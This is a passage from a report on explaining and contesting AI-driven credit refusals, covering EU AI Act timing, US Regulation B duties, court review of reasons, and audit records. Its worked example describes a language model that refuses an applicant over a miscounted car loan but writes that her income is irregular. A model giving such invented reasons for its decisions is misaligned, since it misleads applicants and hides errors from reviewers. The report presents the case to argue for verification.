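It isn't entirely clear whether people can already use this right. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments published the month before postponed the main rules for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise stresses that only certain obligations and types of system have later dates. The postponed rules are in the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in its ninth, so the right has probably applied since August 2026.

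However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and a lender could argue that until they apply there are no high-risk systems to explain. Courts haven't settled this point, so it would be unwise for a lender to wait until December 2027 to give explanations. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* also lists a grace period for organisations' duty under Article 26(11) to tell people when they use high-risk systems in decisions about them. Until that period ends, an applicant may have a right to an explanation without knowing that there was an AI system to ask about.

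### What US law asks for

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces American lenders' duty to explain credit refusals to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons". Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons from a credit scoring system must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason.

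These rules require a faithful explanation, partly to deter discrimination. If lenders could give any plausible reason, a lender that refused someone because of her race could blame her income. But the commentary lets lenders pick the principal reasons in different ways. Our bank would list income and debt if it compared the applicant with the average, but only debt if it compared her with people who just passed. She also wouldn't learn from a notice listing "debt" that paying off £2,000 would have been enough.

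The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on what this means for AI and then withdrew it. In its first circular, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency told lenders not to use complex algorithms if they then couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told them not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons weren't the real ones.

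In May 2025 the agency withdrew both, along with dozens of other documents. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it wants to keep only guidance that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, that it is cutting back its own enforcement, and that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". It also noted that guidance is generally not binding. The withdrawal therefore left in place the Act, the regulation and the duty to give the principal reasons.

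The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by the audit office of the US Congress, lists changes on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a lender's practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. An applicant who suspects discrimination will probably now depend more on evidence of the lender's real reasons, which a notice giving false reasons would hide.

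There may be newer guidance, but the evidence for it is poor. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, repeating that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use machine learning. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders. No such circular appeared in the CFPB's *Recent updates* in early December 2026, though that list may not include circulars. His description is also very close to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, so he may have confused the two. Lenders have the duty he describes either way, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

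### How courts deal with human reasons

Judges and officials may be no better than the estate agents at knowing what swayed them, and courts mostly don't try to find out. A judge writes down what she found and the reasons for her decision. An appeal court then checks whether the evidence supports her findings, whether the law allows her reasons, and whether they lead to her result. When US courts review a government agency's decision, they normally judge it on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and don't accept better grounds that its lawyers think of later. These courts seldom question officials about their private thinking.

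Under this system, a judgment can stand if the reasons given for it are good, even if they weren't what led the judge to the decision. That is often acceptable, because the losing party still gets an answer to her arguments. Some appeals go further, with the whole case heard again, so the first decision-maker's thinking no longer matters.

The real cause of a decision does matter when it would be unlawful, as in discrimination. Courts then look for it much as psychologists do. If a landlord says he rejected an applicant because of her low income, her lawyer can look for tenants he accepted who earned less. One or two may be enough to make his reason look like a pretext.

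Review doesn't catch every wrong decision. An official who reviews a colleague's refusal may lean towards it, as the estate agents leaned towards the asking price. But people can use appeal and review to correct a wrong decision without knowing what caused it, and this part of the law can carry over to AI systems.

### What an applicant needs in order to contest a decision

For an appeal against a language model's decision, the reviewer and the applicant need things that they can check without asking the model.

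| What the bank needs | In the loan example | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs used | Income 40 and debt 12, with the document behind each figure | Show that a figure is wrong or out of date |
| The rule applied | The formula, the pass mark, and the date they took effect | Argue that the bank misapplied the rule, or that it is unfair |
| A reviewer with power to change the result | An officer who can approve the loan against the system's advice | Bring up facts that the rule ignores |
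| A record | The model's version, its instructions, everything it read, and what it wrote | Have someone check the letter against what happened |

The inputs are hard to list because a model that reads a whole application takes in the covering letter, the address and any emails the software has attached, any of which might influence it. The bank should keep the exact text but shouldn't call all of it "the information we relied on", because a list of what the model read doesn't show what affected the decision. Removing unneeded material from the application before the model reads it makes the list shorter and more accurate.

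When a model only extracts a loan applicant's figures and a formula makes the decision, the bank can calculate exactly how much each figure contributed to the decision and what changes would have reversed it. If the bank only asks the model to "assess whether this person can afford the loan", there is no rule for anyone to check.

The bank might still want a language model to put those results into plain words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studies this arrangement. The model receives the three facts with the largest SHAP values, the person's details, and protected attributes that the prediction didn't use, along with instructions to tailor the explanation to that person. A man and a woman with identical finances could then get different letters about the same decision. The bank doesn't need to supply protected attributes, and it can check each letter against the figures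 before sending it.

The reviewer needs the original documents, enough time, and permission to disagree. Ideally she reaches her own view before she sees the score. If she upholds 200 refusals out of 200, either the system is excellent or she isn't reviewing the refusals properly. The bank can find out which by adding ten files with known mistakes to her caseload and counting how many she catches.

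The record has to be complete on the day of the decision, because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time of an appeal, and rerunning the case on the new version won't show what the old one did. If the old version is still available, the reviewer should run the case on it several times. If a refusal becomes an approval in four runs out of ten, a person should decide the case again, even if the reasons in the letter sound convincing.

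### What an invented reason does to an appeal

Suppose the applicant's debts of 12 include a £3,000 car loan that she paid off in March. She really owes 9, so her score is 80 − 27 = 53 and she should have got the loan. The bank lets a language model apply the formula and write the letter. The model counts the car loan, refuses her, and writes that her income is too irregular.

She appeals with twelve identical payslips. A reviewer who looks only at the stated reason will agree that her income is regular, but he still has a score of 44 to consider. He might approve the loan anyway, and then the bank never learns that its system counts old debts. He might run the model again and get a new reason that she has had no chance to answer, such as her short time in the job. Or he might uphold the refusal because of the score. In each case she has proved that her income is regular, but the mistake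 remains uncorrected. If the letter had given "debts of £12,000" as the reason, she could have settled the matter with one bank statement.

Applicants whose income really is irregular will find the same sentence convincing and won't appeal, even if the bank has made the same mistake about their debts. The low number of successful appeals will then make the system look more accurate than it is. When managers sort those appeals by stated reason, they will look for the fault in how the system handles income.

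An invented reason also misleads people who want to get a different decision next time. An applicant who is told that her income is too unsteady, when the real reason is her car loan, may turn down seasonal work, apply again a year later, and be refused again because the loan is still on her file.

Before sending a refusal letter, the bank can run the application again with the stated problem removed. If the stated problem is irregular income and the model still refuses the applicant when her income is changed to a regular one, that reason can't be enough to explain the refusal, and the letter shouldn't give it as the only reason. If nobody can find a reason that passes this check, a person should decide the case from scratch and give reasons the bank is prepared to defend.
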